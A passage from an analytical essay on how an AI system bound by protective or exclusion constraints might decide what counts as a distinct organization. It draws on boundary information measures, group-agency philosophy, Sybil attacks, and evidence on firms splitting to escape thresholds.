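If the boundary were perfect, the outside could affect Elm's next step only through P, and Elm's inside could affect the world only through A. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information. Written I(X; Y | Z), this is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces your uncertainty about X when you already know Z:

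I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

H stands for uncertainty, which is one bit for a fair coin toss. If t is the present moment and t+1 the next, the leakage inward and outward is

Infiltration = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = Aggₜ I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

where Agg combines the results over time, for instance by taking their average or their maximum. Infiltration is zero if somebody who knows everything about Elm and its boundary today could not predict Elm's next step any better by also looking at the outside world.

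A simple case has one variable on each side. Suppose Alder's managers privately decide each day whether Elm should make more or less, with equal probability, and Elm's plan for the next day is also either "more" or "less". Nothing else varies. Before you learn the decision, your uncertainty about the plan is one bit. If the plan matches the decision 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

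so the infiltration is about 0.53 bits a day. It would be one bit if they always matched and zero if they matched only half the time.

Suppose Alder puts the same decision in a purchase order, and Elm always obeys it. The order is part of P, so once you know it, also knowing Alder's private decision doesn't help you predict what Elm will do. The infiltration is zero even though Alder decides everything. Critch's formula measures influence that bypasses the boundary, not control, and the result depends on which channels somebody has assigned to P. Elm may have an excellent boundary if a manager's spoken instructions count as incoming messages, but it has a poor one if they count as part of Alder's private affairs.

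The formula also misses power that nobody uses. If Alder could dictate Elm's plans but never changed its mind, the formula would have no variation to detect. The leakage would be zero, although CFIUS would count such power as control. Using the average instead of the maximum would also hide a brief break-in. A single day with 0.53 bits of infiltration in a year of 250 working days gives an average of about 0.002 bits.

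Critch also requires the inside and its boundary to make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going. Fir might fail that condition, because its nominee signs whatever Alder sends. A system can also open its own boundary without being violated. In Critch's example, two single-celled paramecia open up to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other as long as each acts on its own decision process. Elm could similarly sign a contract that gives Alder's managers access to its computers.

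But an attacker can also exploit how a system decides what to let in. A reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asked whether a viral infection is a violation, given that cells often let the virus in much as they let in nutrients. The corporate equivalent is a fraudulent email that persuades an employee to hand over a password. The email arrives through the proper channel, so an AI could not rely on low infiltration alone to show that Elm had consented.

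### Which boundary is Elm's?

Suppose somebody has settled which channels belong to each boundary and measured the average leakage in both directions, in bits a day. The figures are invented:

- Alder's sales department: 0.1
- Alder's engineering department: 0.1
- Elm: 0.5
- Alder without Elm: 0.5
- Alder and Elm together: 0.05

With a cutoff of 0.2 bits, both departments qualify as separate systems, and so does the combination of Alder and Elm. Neither registered company qualifies on its own, because so much information passes between them. The sales department therefore has a better claim to be an organization than Alder does.

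That result isn't absurd, since two departments may deal with each other through forms and monthly meetings while Alder's managers use Elm's computers all day. But Critch's definition requires only approximate separation and sets no cutoff, so somebody has to choose one. Choosing the candidate with the lowest leakage would not work, because that would always be the whole world, which has nothing outside it to leak to or from. A company with 10,000 staff will also usually leak more than a team of two because more happens there. Dividing the leakage by the number of staff would correct for that but might favour large groups.

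Nested boundaries fit naturally with Critch's account, whose examples run from cells to nations. They are also fairly harmless under a protective constraint, because an AI can ask for permission at each boundary it crosses. If it wants a file in the sales department, it can ask both the department and Alder. Problems arise when a company's boundary fails the test. On these figures, Elm has no boundary of its own, so Alder's consent would be enough to open Elm's accounts, and Elm's owners could reasonably object. Under an exclusion constraint, the AI needs to know which one system the ban covers, and a list of nested systems doesn't show whether that is a department, Alder, or Alder and Elm together.

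### Demski's objection

Critch calls his boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a model from the rest. Once you know the values of those variables, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. The AI researcher Abram Demski argued in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that such a blanket can't mark out an agent, and he credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat.

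Demski starts with a model of the physical world that has a variable for each place and time. If an agent always stands still, you can draw a blanket around the places it occupies. But if it moves in response to what it sees, it will be in different places in different possible histories. The blanket has to be the same set of variables in all of them, so it can't contain the whole agent and nothing else. You could avoid this by giving the agent its own variable that follows it, but then you would already have identified the agent and wouldn't need the blanket.

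John Wentworth, another AI researcher, replied that the blanket can consist of any quantities you can calculate from the state of the world, such as the temperature of a person's skin wherever the person is, so it does not have to be a fixed set of places. Demski then accepted that the argument had assumed too close a link between the blanket and a causal model. Wentworth agreed that the simplest version leaves out something about where the agent is.

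Their exchange left a problem with Critch's definition, which needs to distinguish the parts of the boundary that carry influence inward from those that carry it outward. If the boundary consists of arbitrary calculated quantities, that distinction may no longer be clear. Another commenter argued that Critch already lets the boundary depend on the state of the world, and Demski noted that Critch wants only approximate separation, so Critch's boundary isn't strictly a Markov blanket. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* records an earlier conversation in which Demski knew of no framework that worked but saw no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist. Three other researchers disagreed with Demski's criticism.

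Companies also move, in that their parts change. Elm replaces its computers, hires people and changes its bank, so a list of its machines from Monday may be wrong by Friday. Wentworth's reply, applied to companies, would be to define the boundary by role, as "whatever machines Elm's administrator manages". That works only if somebody already knows who the administrator is, and Elm's may be an employee of Alder. Companies at least have a register that lists their names and some officers to start from. The leakage measure could then test whether a boundary drawn around those people is real, but it could not find Elm without that starting point.

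### Faking separation

Alder can give Elm its own letterhead, board minutes and bank account for perhaps a few thousand dollars to make it look independent. Thompson's figures suggest that this would do little to persuade a court if the two still shared staff and business activities. Real separation costs more. If Elm needed $200,000 a year for its own computers and $300,000 a year for managers who could say no to Alder, the separation would cost $500,000 a year, plus whatever Alder had gained from running Elm directly.

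Alder could get around Critch's formula by turning its managers' instructions into very detailed purchase orders. This might take a clerk some time and cause a short delay, but the infiltration would fall to zero without giving Elm any more freedom. An auditor could respond by reading the orders, since independent suppliers don't usually let a customer choose their staff or set their working hours. But the auditor would then be judging who has control, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

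Alder could also hide the connection from anyone with incomplete data. Suppose it sends Elm a daily message that says "up" or "down", and a secret code reverses the meaning on randomly chosen days. An auditor who had the messages and Elm's plans, but not the code, would find no relationship between the messages and the plans. Missing data can also make independent organizations look connected. Two independent bakeries may both bake less when flour gets expensive, and an auditor with no record of the flour price might think one was instructing the other.

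Critch's variables describe the world completely, and no auditor has data like that. Even a rough estimate would need long records of what both companies planned, said and did. If the boundary had only ten yes-or-no features, they could combine in 1,024 ways, and daily records from a year of 250 working days would miss most of them. The legal versions need less data, but much of it is just as private, including loan agreements, payroll records, management emails and logs of who used which computer.

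An AI enforcing a ban could require some of these records before providing service, and Elm could decide whether the service was worth the disclosure. An AI following a protective constraint doesn't have that option, because it might have to read Elm's logs and emails to learn whether Elm's files lie inside Alder's boundary, and it may not read them until it knows whose permission it needs. It can start with what Alder and Elm choose to show it, such as their service contract or a written statement from Elm's officers. If those don't answer the question, it should ask both Alder's and Elm's officers for consent.

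## Group agency as the test of what counts as an organization

Asking Elm's officers for consent makes sense only if Elm can decide something for itself. Under the agency test, that ability makes a collective an organization, regardless of who owns it or whether it is registered. Philosophers disagree about which collectives have this ability, and some think none do.

### What makes a group an agent

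The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the best-known account in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They start with what any agent needs, then argue that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can meet those requirements. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they treat three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient:

- The agent has states that represent how things are, which work like beliefs.
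- It has states that motivate it, which work like desires or goals.
- It can process these states and act on them.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives the example of a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. A company can also act on a belief and a goal, and it doesn't need to feel anything to do so. The belief might be a sales forecast that the board has adopted, the goal a profit target, and the action an order for new machinery.

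Many collectives are not group agents. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing about what they do. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need, because the individuals are still the ones acting. The union behind the strike could still be a group agent.

List counts a group as an agent if that is the only good way to explain its overall behaviour, even if its members fight over its aims for years. So Critch's country with a divided government could still pass, unless it were so deeply divided that nobody could explain what it did without treating its factions separately.

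### Why a board can't always follow its majority

List and Pettit argue that a group's beliefs are not just whatever most of its members believe, so "the board thinks" does not simply mean "most directors think". Their main argument for this is the discursive dilemma, which *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) presents as a generalization of a paradox that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges.

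Suppose Alder has three directors, who agree that Alder should buy Elm if Elm's product works and Alder can afford the price, and not otherwise. They vote as follows:

| | Does the product work? | Can Alder afford it? | Should Alder buy Elm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the board, voting by majority, accepts both reasons for buying Elm and rejects the purchase that follows from them. If Elm's owners asked why Alder had turned them down, the board could not give a reason without contradicting one of its own votes.

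The board can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the two reasons and accepting what follows. It then buys Elm, although two of the three directors oppose the purchase. Or it can vote only on the purchase and reject it, but then it has to give up one of the reasons that a majority accepts, or take no position on it. If the board votes only on the reasons, and there are three of them and each director rejects a different one, every reason passes by two votes to one and the board buys a company that none of its directors wants to buy.

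This contradiction isn't rare. If each director is independently and equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on the two reasons, 6 of the 64 ways the board could divide produce it, or about 9%. The figure approaches 25% as the group grows. Real directors influence one another through discussion, which could raise or lower the rate.

Changing the voting procedure doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected questions like these, no procedure can simultaneously allow members any consistent set of views, count members equally, treat every question in the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent result. To be consistent, a group has to give up one of the other conditions, usually the equal treatment of questions. Pettit argues that any group with declared purposes will meet this problem and has to apply the discipline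 of reason to the group as a whole. Alder's directors might vote on the product in January and the price in March, then find in June that those votes commit them to a purchase most of them oppose.

The board's view still depends entirely on the directors and the procedure they use. But counting the directors' views on a question is not enough to establish the board's view on it. So an AI that emailed Birch's three directors one by one and got two favorable replies would not have Birch's consent. The board may already have adopted a policy that rules the request out.

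### Decision structures and interpretation

Peter French, an American philosopher, had already proposed a criterion in the 1970s that is easier to check. He thought a corporation could have intentions of its own because it has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who holds which position and rules for when a decision by the people in those positions counts as the corporation's. If a director says over dinner that Alder should buy Elm, that is only the director's opinion. It becomes Alder's decision if the director proposes it at a properly called meeting and the motion passes.

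An AI could read much of this structure in a company's constitution and minutes, but the chart may not match how people actually make decisions. Elm's chart would show its own directors at the top and leave out the managers at Alder who give the orders. French also distinguished organized bodies from mere collections of people, such as a crowd at a bus stop. Critics have replied that this is a difference of degree. A crowd that starts a queue and appoints someone to complain to the bus company has begun to acquire a decision structure.

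Deborah Tollefsen's *Interpreting Organizations* defends interpretationism, the view that something is an intentional agent if and only if others can interpret it as one. An organization qualifies because it has a rational point of view from which it deliberates, and that point of view carries authority and responsibility. According to a review of her later book, *Groups as Agents*, interpreters assume that the organization is rational and attribute to it the beliefs and goals that a rational agent in its position ought to have. They don't need to know how it works inside, just as people can understand a neighbour without a brain scan.

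This would suit an AI that sees only a company's letters and orders. However, List thinks that being interpretable as an agent is good evidence of agency, but that an agent must actually meet the three conditions. The difference matters for Elm, whose behaviour might look sensible only because sensible people at Alder are directing it.

List's 2021 paper also describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware instead of electronics. A company takes in information from many sources, updates its beliefs and acts, with people doing the work that circuits do in a computer. If that is right, how a system processes information and acts matters more for agency than what it is made of, and a company staffed largely by software could qualify as a group agent by the same criteria as one staffed by people.

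### Whether there are group agents at all

Kirk Ludwig thinks collective action can be explained without group agents. When two people paint a house together, there is one event with two agents, and nothing is gained by adding a third agent called "the pair". *From Individual to Plural Agency* (Ludwig 2016) gives this analysis and explains shared intention through what each member intends. *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (Ludwig 2017) extends the analysis to corporations and nation states. Bratman, in his review of the 2017 book, says Ludwig wants to show the continuity between painting a house together and what an institution does.

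On an account like this, "Alder signed the lease" means roughly that a manager signed it, and that the people involved had accepted a system of roles in which that manager's signature binds the company. The full description would be very long but would mention only people, their intentions and the roles they recognize. If it explains everything the group agent was supposed to explain, there is no need to assume that a group agent exists.

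Strategic voting gives the sceptics a second argument. Suppose Alder's board decides by voting on the two reasons, and Ben, who opposes the purchase, can see that it will go through if he votes honestly. He thinks the product works, but he votes that it doesn't. The board's official view is now that the product is faulty, even though two of its three members think it works. Anyone who treated the board as a single agent would conclude that it had misjudged the evidence. They would have to look at the individual members to find out that Ben had lied.

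An older view holds that corporate agency is a legal fiction. When a court says that a company intended something, it is attributing an officer's intention to the company under a legal rule. The company would have no intentions without that rule, just as a chess king would have no powers without the rules of chess.

List replies that if we can't explain the behaviour of firms and states without treating them as agents, we have provisional grounds for thinking that they are agents, much as we accept gravity because physics needs it. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and scholars of international relations explained much of the Cold War by treating the United States and the Soviet Union as strategic players. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* adds that if such statements were false, lawyers, journalists and social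 scientists would be spreading falsehoods constantly. This argument is weak, since people also say that the sun rises and nobody is misled. The entry also notes that you can reject the metaphor view without believing in a group mind.

List's argument depends on group agents being indispensable, which Ludwig denies. The discursive dilemma doesn't settle the matter, because Ludwig could accept every vote in the table and still say that there are only three directors and a procedure. The debate continues in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals: Do Groups Really Exist?* (Spiegel 2026), which sets List and Pettit's account against research on how human cooperation evolved.

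An AI can use the test without settling this debate. If Ludwig is right, it can check whether people have set up roles and procedures that turn some of their decisions into decisions for all of them and guide what they do next. Most collectives that pass List and Pettit's version would probably pass this one. The legal fiction view would change the results more, because a group that the law doesn't recognize would have no agency, and the agency test would become something like the registration test.

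### Which of the six companies pass

Fir fails the test because its nominee signs whatever Alder sends, so Fir has no beliefs or goals apart from Alder's. Most shell companies would also fail, because they have no staff to form a view or act on it.

Alder and Dogwood pass the test if they have working boards. So does Birch, as long as its directors consider Birch's own interests, which the owners of the other 40% will want them to do. Cedar might fail. If its two owners appoint equal numbers of directors and the two sides disagree about everything for a year, Cedar may be unable to act on any view. But it would be odd to conclude that Cedar had stopped being an organization for that year and that an AI was free to look through its files.

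Whether Elm counts as an agent depends on how much its staff decide. If they only carry out Alder's instructions, Elm is closer to a department than to an agent. If they also decide whom to hire, which bills to pay first and how to keep the machines running, Elm has beliefs and goals of its own within a narrow range. The three conditions don't specify how wide that range must be, so somebody would have to choose a minimum.

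An AI can also use the test to identify organizations that no register lists. A tenants' campaign passes if it has a committee that adopts a plan, keeps to it when members change their minds, and spends the campaign's money on it. An AI that wanted to read the campaign's membership list would then know to ask the committee. A criminal gang with a leader and a treasurer would probably pass too, which would help an AI apply a ban to the gang's purchases, not just to the members it can name.

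### Overlapping agents

If Alder's managers set one strategy and one budget for Alder, Birch and Cedar together, the corporate group is an agent, and Birch is still an agent within it. Some of Alder's departments may be agents as well. Agents can also overlap without one containing the other, since Cedar could belong both to Alder's group and to a second group run by its other owner.

Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, considers a harder case, in which distinct groups have the same members at all times. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo also make up the entire boards of Birch and Cedar. If all three approve an AI's request to read some accounts, their approval alone doesn't show which company has consented. The members know, because they know which board was meeting. Strohmaier argues that functionalism, which identifies an agent by its inner workings, can handle such cases and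 that interpretivism can't. He counts List and Pettit among the interpretivists, though List's later paper rejects that view in favour of a stronger realism. The AI would need the minutes, or at least a statement of which company the three were acting for.

Overlap between agents can make a ban ambiguous, just as nested boundaries can. The company called Alder and the larger group are both agents, so whoever wrote the ban has to specify which one it covers.

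### Looking for agency from outside

List compares two tests of outward behaviour. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine intelligent if it can pass for a human in conversation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed counting something as an intentional system if treating it as one lets you predict much of what it does. Dennett's test is easier to apply to companies because it concerns decisions rather than conversation.

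An AI could test whether it predicts Elm's decisions better by assuming that Elm does what is best for Elm or what is best for Alder. Suppose the AI has records of 40 decisions, and both assumptions predict the same choice in 30 of them. Only the other 10 help it choose between the assumptions, and in 9 of those Elm did what was best for Alder. If Elm were independent and followed its own interest 80% of the time, the chance of it favoring Alder in at least 9 of the 10 would be about 4 in a million.

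That isn't conclusive, because Elm sells only to Alder. An independent company with a single customer might also give way nine times out of ten, because losing the customer would ruin it. The AI would have to find decisions that hurt Elm even after counting the value of keeping Alder as a customer, such as selling below cost for years with no prospect of recovering the loss, and there may be very few of them.

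Behaviour alone may also provide too little evidence of group agency. *Explaining collective agency* argues that an interpreter shouldn't treat an organized collective as a black box and has to know something about its members' beliefs and intentions. Ben's dishonest vote illustrates why. The best inside evidence that a group agent is distinct from its members is a decision that most of them opposed but carried out because the group's earlier decisions required it. An AI would need both the minutes and the directors' honest opinions to recognize such a decision.

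An AI could also talk to the organization. Pettit calls a group "conversable" if others can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. For example, the AI could point out that Elm promised delivery in March in one letter and May in another, and ask which is right. A working organization would normally correct one of the letters and then keep to the answer.

Alder could easily stage all of this for Fir. A clerk or a language model with Fir's earlier letters could keep its story consistent, and the model could also write minutes for meetings that never took place. If the tester sees only documents and replies, this might cost a few dollars a month. Alder would find it harder to fake a history of decisions that cost it money, because it would have to lose the money.

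Fir might even become a real agent by imitating one well enough. Suppose Alder gave Fir an AI system that kept its own records, pursued targets and placed orders. On Tollefsen's view, Fir would be an agent as soon as treating it as one made sense of what it did. On List's view, the system could actually meet the three conditions, and the lack of human staff would not disqualify it. Yet its target could be to buy whatever Alder is barred from buying. Fir would then be an agent without being independent of Alder, much as a loyal employee is an agent who serves an employer. An AI that used the agency test to apply a ban would treat Fir as a separate organization and serve it.

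Some groups would rather hide their agency. A gang facing a ban, for example, has good reason to say that it is only a set of friends, and it can support the claim by writing nothing down. This makes the gang somewhat less efficient, but most gangs already avoid keeping records of their meetings.

### Whether a group agent deserves respect

None of this settles whether an AI owes a group anything. A wasp has goals and acts on them, but few people think this alone gives it a right to privacy. Philosophers who accept that groups can be agents disagree about the moral standing of those groups.

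French went furthest, arguing that corporations can be full moral persons, with the usual privileges, rights and duties. Tollefsen, in *Groups as Agents*, argues that certain groups deserve to be held morally accountable. Such accountability gives other people a reason to blame a company, but it doesn't by itself give the company a claim to be left alone.

Pettit's 2003 essay calls groups that reason collectively "intentional and personal subjects", which sounds close to French's view. But his later book with List ties the rights of corporations to human interests, and List's paper develops the same position. List distinguishes legal personhood, a package of legal powers and duties, from moral personhood, which means mattering for one's own sake. A university needs to own buildings and sign contracts to do its work, so the law should let it, but only because the work benefits people. List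 calls such rights derivative. A company should have them when they serve those who matter in themselves, mainly human beings and perhaps other animals.

List holds that nothing can matter in itself unless it is conscious or at least has the potential to be. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2016) applies integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how tightly a system combines information. List's 2021 paper concludes that there is very good reason to think companies are not conscious, because they have nothing like the dense internal feedback of a mammal's brain. Integrated information theory is controversial, but List suggests that other theories of consciousness might give the same result. List also mentions that the philosopher Silver would extend a certain moral status to corporations.

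On List's account, a company can be responsible for what it does without mattering for its own sake. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, almost 200 people died. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the ferry company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List would hold the company itself responsible in such a case, provided it can make moral judgments, has the relevant information and controls its choices.

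On Ludwig's view, there is no group agent to respect, so if an AI wrongs anybody by reading Birch's accounts, it must wrong Birch's owners, staff or customers. In practice this is close to List's position, because both trace the wrong to people. It also fits Lakin and davidad's dialogue, which treats humans as the central case for the boundaries proposal and institutions as an uncertain borderline case.

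If they are right, agency is a poor guide to what a protective constraint should cover. A shell company set up only to hold a retired couple's house fails the agency test, but a thief who emptied its bank account would harm the couple as much as if the account were in their own names. A gang that extorts money from shopkeepers may easily pass the test, yet its privacy as a gang deserves very little weight, though its members keep their rights as individuals.

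Agency matters more when the AI needs permission, because only something that can consider a request can agree to it. The couple's company can't consider a request by itself, so the AI should ask the couple, or whoever has legal authority to act for the company. If a collective has a working procedure for making decisions, as the tenants' campaign does, the AI should submit its request through that procedure rather than accept the first yes from a member.

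## Splitting and restructuring to change the answer

Alder could cheaply make Fir look like an organization that thinks for itself, but making Elm truly independent would cost far more. A company can change its answer under any of the tests, and it has a reason to do so when the new answer is worth more than the new structure costs. In symbols, restructuring pays if

B × T > F + R × T

where B is the yearly benefit of the new answer, T is the number of years it will last, F is the one-off cost of the new structure and R is the yearly cost of keeping it.

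Suppose a ban covers Birch, and the service it has lost is worth $300,000 a year for three years, or $900,000 in all. Birch as a whole is worth $10 million. The table gives invented costs of escaping the ban under four of the tests.

| Test | What Alder and Birch give up | One-off cost | Yearly cost | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A filing fee and some bookkeeping for a new company | $1,000 | $5,000 | $16,000 |
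| Ownership | 11% of Birch, which Alder sells in a hurry at a 20% discount | $220,000 | $0 | $220,000 |
| Control | Alder's power to make Birch buy from it | $0 | $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| Integration | Shared computers and managers | $0 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |

At these prices it pays to get around the registration and ownership tests but not the other two. If the service were worth $1 million a year, it would pay to get around any of them.

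Alder escapes the ownership test by selling shares worth $1.1 million for $880,000, so it loses $220,000 rather than the shares' full value. It may still run Birch with the 49% it keeps if the other shareholders are small and divided.

Changing the answer under the control and integration tests costs more because Alder has to give up something it uses. But if Alder really gives up its power over Birch, "separate" becomes the right answer, and whoever wrote the ban may have no objection. The cost of a convincing fake matters more. Alder could sell the shares to a friend who secretly promises to vote as instructed, but it probably couldn't ask a court to enforce that promise, and it would risk a penalty if anybody found out. A 10% chance of a $5 million penalty adds $500,000 to the expected cost, far more than a filing fee.

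### Shedding companies and multiplying them

Alder benefits from removing companies from its group under an exclusion constraint, as when it sells its stake in Birch down to 49%, but it can benefit from adding companies under a protective constraint.

Suppose an AI manages a warehouse that ten companies share, and each tenant gets one vote on any change and 100 free requests a day. If one tenant, Alder, registers ten more companies as tenants, it has 11 of the 20 votes and 1,100 free requests a day. If each tenant had a veto instead of a vote, the extra companies would mainly add delay, because Alder could already stop the AI with one refusal, and the AI would now have to ask it 11 times instead of once.

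Treating all 11 as one organization would stop Alder from outvoting the others, but it might also let Alder's officers consent for all of them. The AI can avoid this by counting votes and requests for the whole group while still asking each company before opening its files.

Companies can respond quickly once they know a rule. Some filed early to delay Britain's identity checks, and others used overseas subsidiaries to access Claude.

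### Sybil attacks

Computer scientists would call Alder's move in the warehouse a Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* studies the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers share work without anybody in charge. A network might keep copies of a file on five computers so that one faulty machine can't destroy it. If one attacker is posing as all five, the extra copies don't protect the file.

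Douceur assumes that participants know one another only through messages. Making up a new name costs almost nothing, so the only direct way for two participants to prove that they are different is to do something that one of them couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. Douceur proves four results about this kind of check:

- An attacker with 100 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 100 participants.
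- If the checks don't all happen at the same time, an attacker can pass as any number of participants by finishing one puzzle before starting the next.
- If the network accepts anyone for whom ten members vouch, ten attackers can vouch for any number of invented members.
- If honest members run their checks at different times, even the weakest attacker can pass as several participants. With 1,000 honest members and a requirement of ten vouchers, it can pass as 100.

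These results carry over to companies fairly well. The AI in the warehouse could phone all 11 of Alder's companies at the same moment and ask to speak to an employee at each, because one clerk couldn't answer all the calls at once. However, a group with 5,000 staff would pass this test easily, and so would a clerk with software that can hold a conversation. References from other companies help only if the AI already knows that Alder doesn't own those companies too.

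Douceur concludes that in a large network, only a trusted central authority can reliably prevent the attack. Company registrars are authorities of this kind. But as *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out, the authority has to make sure that each participant gets exactly one identity, and Douceur offers no method for that. A company register gives each company one number but lets one owner register as many companies as the owner will pay for. To share out votes fairly, the AI would have to count owners or groups instead, which requires ownership records that are often missing.

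### When everyone knows the threshold

In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters published a formal theory of how people game a known test, which they called strategic classification. Somebody announces a rule that accepts some applicants and rejects others. Each applicant can then change its features at a cost. An applicant that starts with features x will present whatever features y give the largest value of

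f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is what the applicant gains under the rule by presenting y, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing from x to y. The rule's author wants to judge applicants by what they were before they changed anything, and should therefore choose a rule that allows for the changes.

In the table, each percentage point of Birch that Alder sells costs it $20,000. Suppose the service is worth only $200,000, so an owner will give up at most 10 points to get it. If the ban starts at 50%, every owner with between 50% and just under 60% will sell enough shares to avoid it. The author must lower the threshold to 40% to catch everyone who started with 50% or more. But then an owner with 45%, whom the ban was never meant to cover, has to spend a little over $100,000 to keep the service.

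This remedy doesn't work when changes are nearly free. If forming a new company costs $1,000, a rule based on registered names will fail no matter where the line is. The theory also treats every change as cosmetic, but an owner that sells shares gives up dividends and some of its votes.

### How a Japanese tax split companies

Japan ran something close to an experiment in April 1989, when it introduced a 3% value-added tax (VAT). A business normally owes VAT on its sales minus the VAT it has paid on its purchases. Japan let businesses with yearly sales of up to 500 million yen, then about $3.3 million, skip this calculation. Most could assume that purchases were 80% of sales, which made the tax 0.6% of sales.

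This lowered the tax for any business that bought less than that. A manufacturer whose purchases were 65% of its sales would normally have owed 1.05%. According to *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji, 2006), the shortcut saved such a company up to 2.3 million yen a year. A company with sales of a billion yen didn't qualify, but if it split into two equal companies, both did, and together they saved about 4.6 million yen.

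Registering a new joint-stock company cost at least 150,000 yen in tax, or about $1,000. Income tax might halve the saving to 2.3 million yen a year, which would still cover the registration tax in less than a month. The second company's running costs mattered much more. If they came to an extra 1 million yen a year after tax, the split would gain about 3.75 million yen over three years, but at 2.5 million yen a year it would lose money.

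Japanese law had a rule against such splits, but it was easy to avoid. The rule counted a new company together with its parent only if the parent had set it up with assets instead of cash and related parties closely held its shares. Few companies contributed assets, because an outsider had to value them. Even when the rule applied, a new company in a different industry from its parent became separate for tax purposes in later years.

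Onji looked for the effect in two ways, using a survey of listed Japanese companies and their subsidiaries. The first compared the sales of about 14,800 companies before the tax with those of a similar number afterwards. Companies with sales right at the 500 million yen threshold became 12.4% more common, while those with sales between about 570 and 990 million yen became rarer. Changes in the companies' industry, age and size explained almost none of the increase. Onji repeated the comparison for 1998 and 2000, when that threshold no longer existed, and found no significant shift.

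Companies could also have stayed below the threshold by turning away business, so Onji's second method tested for splitting directly, using 7,619 subsidiaries founded between 1985 and 1998. Onji estimates that the tax accounted for 10.7% to 12.7% of the group companies founded between July 1988 and March 1991. The response came mainly from smaller groups and mostly within a year and a half. Large parents showed no significant response, probably because the savings were too small to matter to them.

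One case involved S-Line, a trucking group with 41 subsidiaries. In November 1988, as the tax was going through parliament, the group founded a company with the same representative, address and phone number as an existing subsidiary. The two had combined sales of 529 million yen, just over the limit. The group founded another company in 1990, then merged it into the older subsidiary in 1994, after Japan had made the shortcut less generous. Onji estimates that the three companies saved about 14 million yen between 1989 and 1991.

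The same estimates imply that between 87% and 89% of the new companies had nothing to do with the tax. A parcel business may want a company in each region, and other groups set up subsidiaries to share a project with a partner, hold a local licence or keep one venture's debts away from the rest. An AI that treated every new subsidiary as attempted evasion would therefore have been wrong nearly nine times out of ten, even when the reward for splitting was highest. The S-Line case suggests better signs, such as a shared address, a shared phone number and combined sales just above a limit.

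Splitting also accounted for a small part of the shortcut's cost. It lost the government about 22 billion yen in 1990, or 3.4% of the revenue it gave up through all its VAT concessions to small businesses. Nearly all the rest went to companies that would have qualified anyway.

A later study, Suzuki and Kawakubo's *Are SMEs Avoiding Compliance Costs?* (2021), used census data on Japanese manufacturers from several rounds of VAT reform and found that companies kept their sales below the thresholds mainly to avoid the work of complying. This doesn't contradict Onji's finding about splitting, since the two studies measure different responses. The later finding suggests that a business might restructure to avoid an AI's questions even if it would have passed.

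British businesses also cluster just below the level of sales at which they must register for VAT. Clustering alone is weak evidence of splitting, because an owner can also stay below the threshold by turning down work or leaving sales out of the books. In addition to the threshold, British law has something like an integration test, which lets the tax authority treat several traders as one if they have separated artificially and have close financial, economic and organizational links.

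### Moving dangerous work into small companies

A company may also split off work to avoid paying for the harm it does. Suppose a factory's dust makes workers ill 20 years later and the damages come to $50 million. If the owner hired a contractor with $100,000 in assets to handle the dust, the workers may collect at most $100,000, and only if the contractor still exists.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that this temptation is strongest when the damages are large and long delayed. They found that the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors changed substantially after American liability rules changed in the early 1970s, and they take this as a sign that larger companies were shedding dangerous work. The evidence is indirect, because a growing number of small companies doesn't show where their work came from.

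*Accidents Waiting to Happen* only partly supports them. It compares accidental pollution releases across American states that introduced strict liability at different times. Under strict liability, a polluter pays even if it was not careless. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, as the theory predicts, but their number did not necessarily grow. This is a reason to doubt that liability generally fills an industry with small companies, although it is not an exact replication because the two studies look at different harms and laws.

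It would be hard to connect this kind of contractor to the factory under any of the tests, because the two need only a contract. Nobody at the factory has to own shares in the contractor or direct its staff. If a ban on a dangerous use of AI covered only the factory, the contractor could place the order openly.

### How AI laws count affiliates

Several American states now put extra duties on large AI developers, and their laws cover the simplest kind of splitting. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or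 through intermediaries.

So Alder gains nothing by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no revenue. All the group's revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI, as Out of Control's *More on SB 53* explains. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model through a subsidiary would be a large developer.

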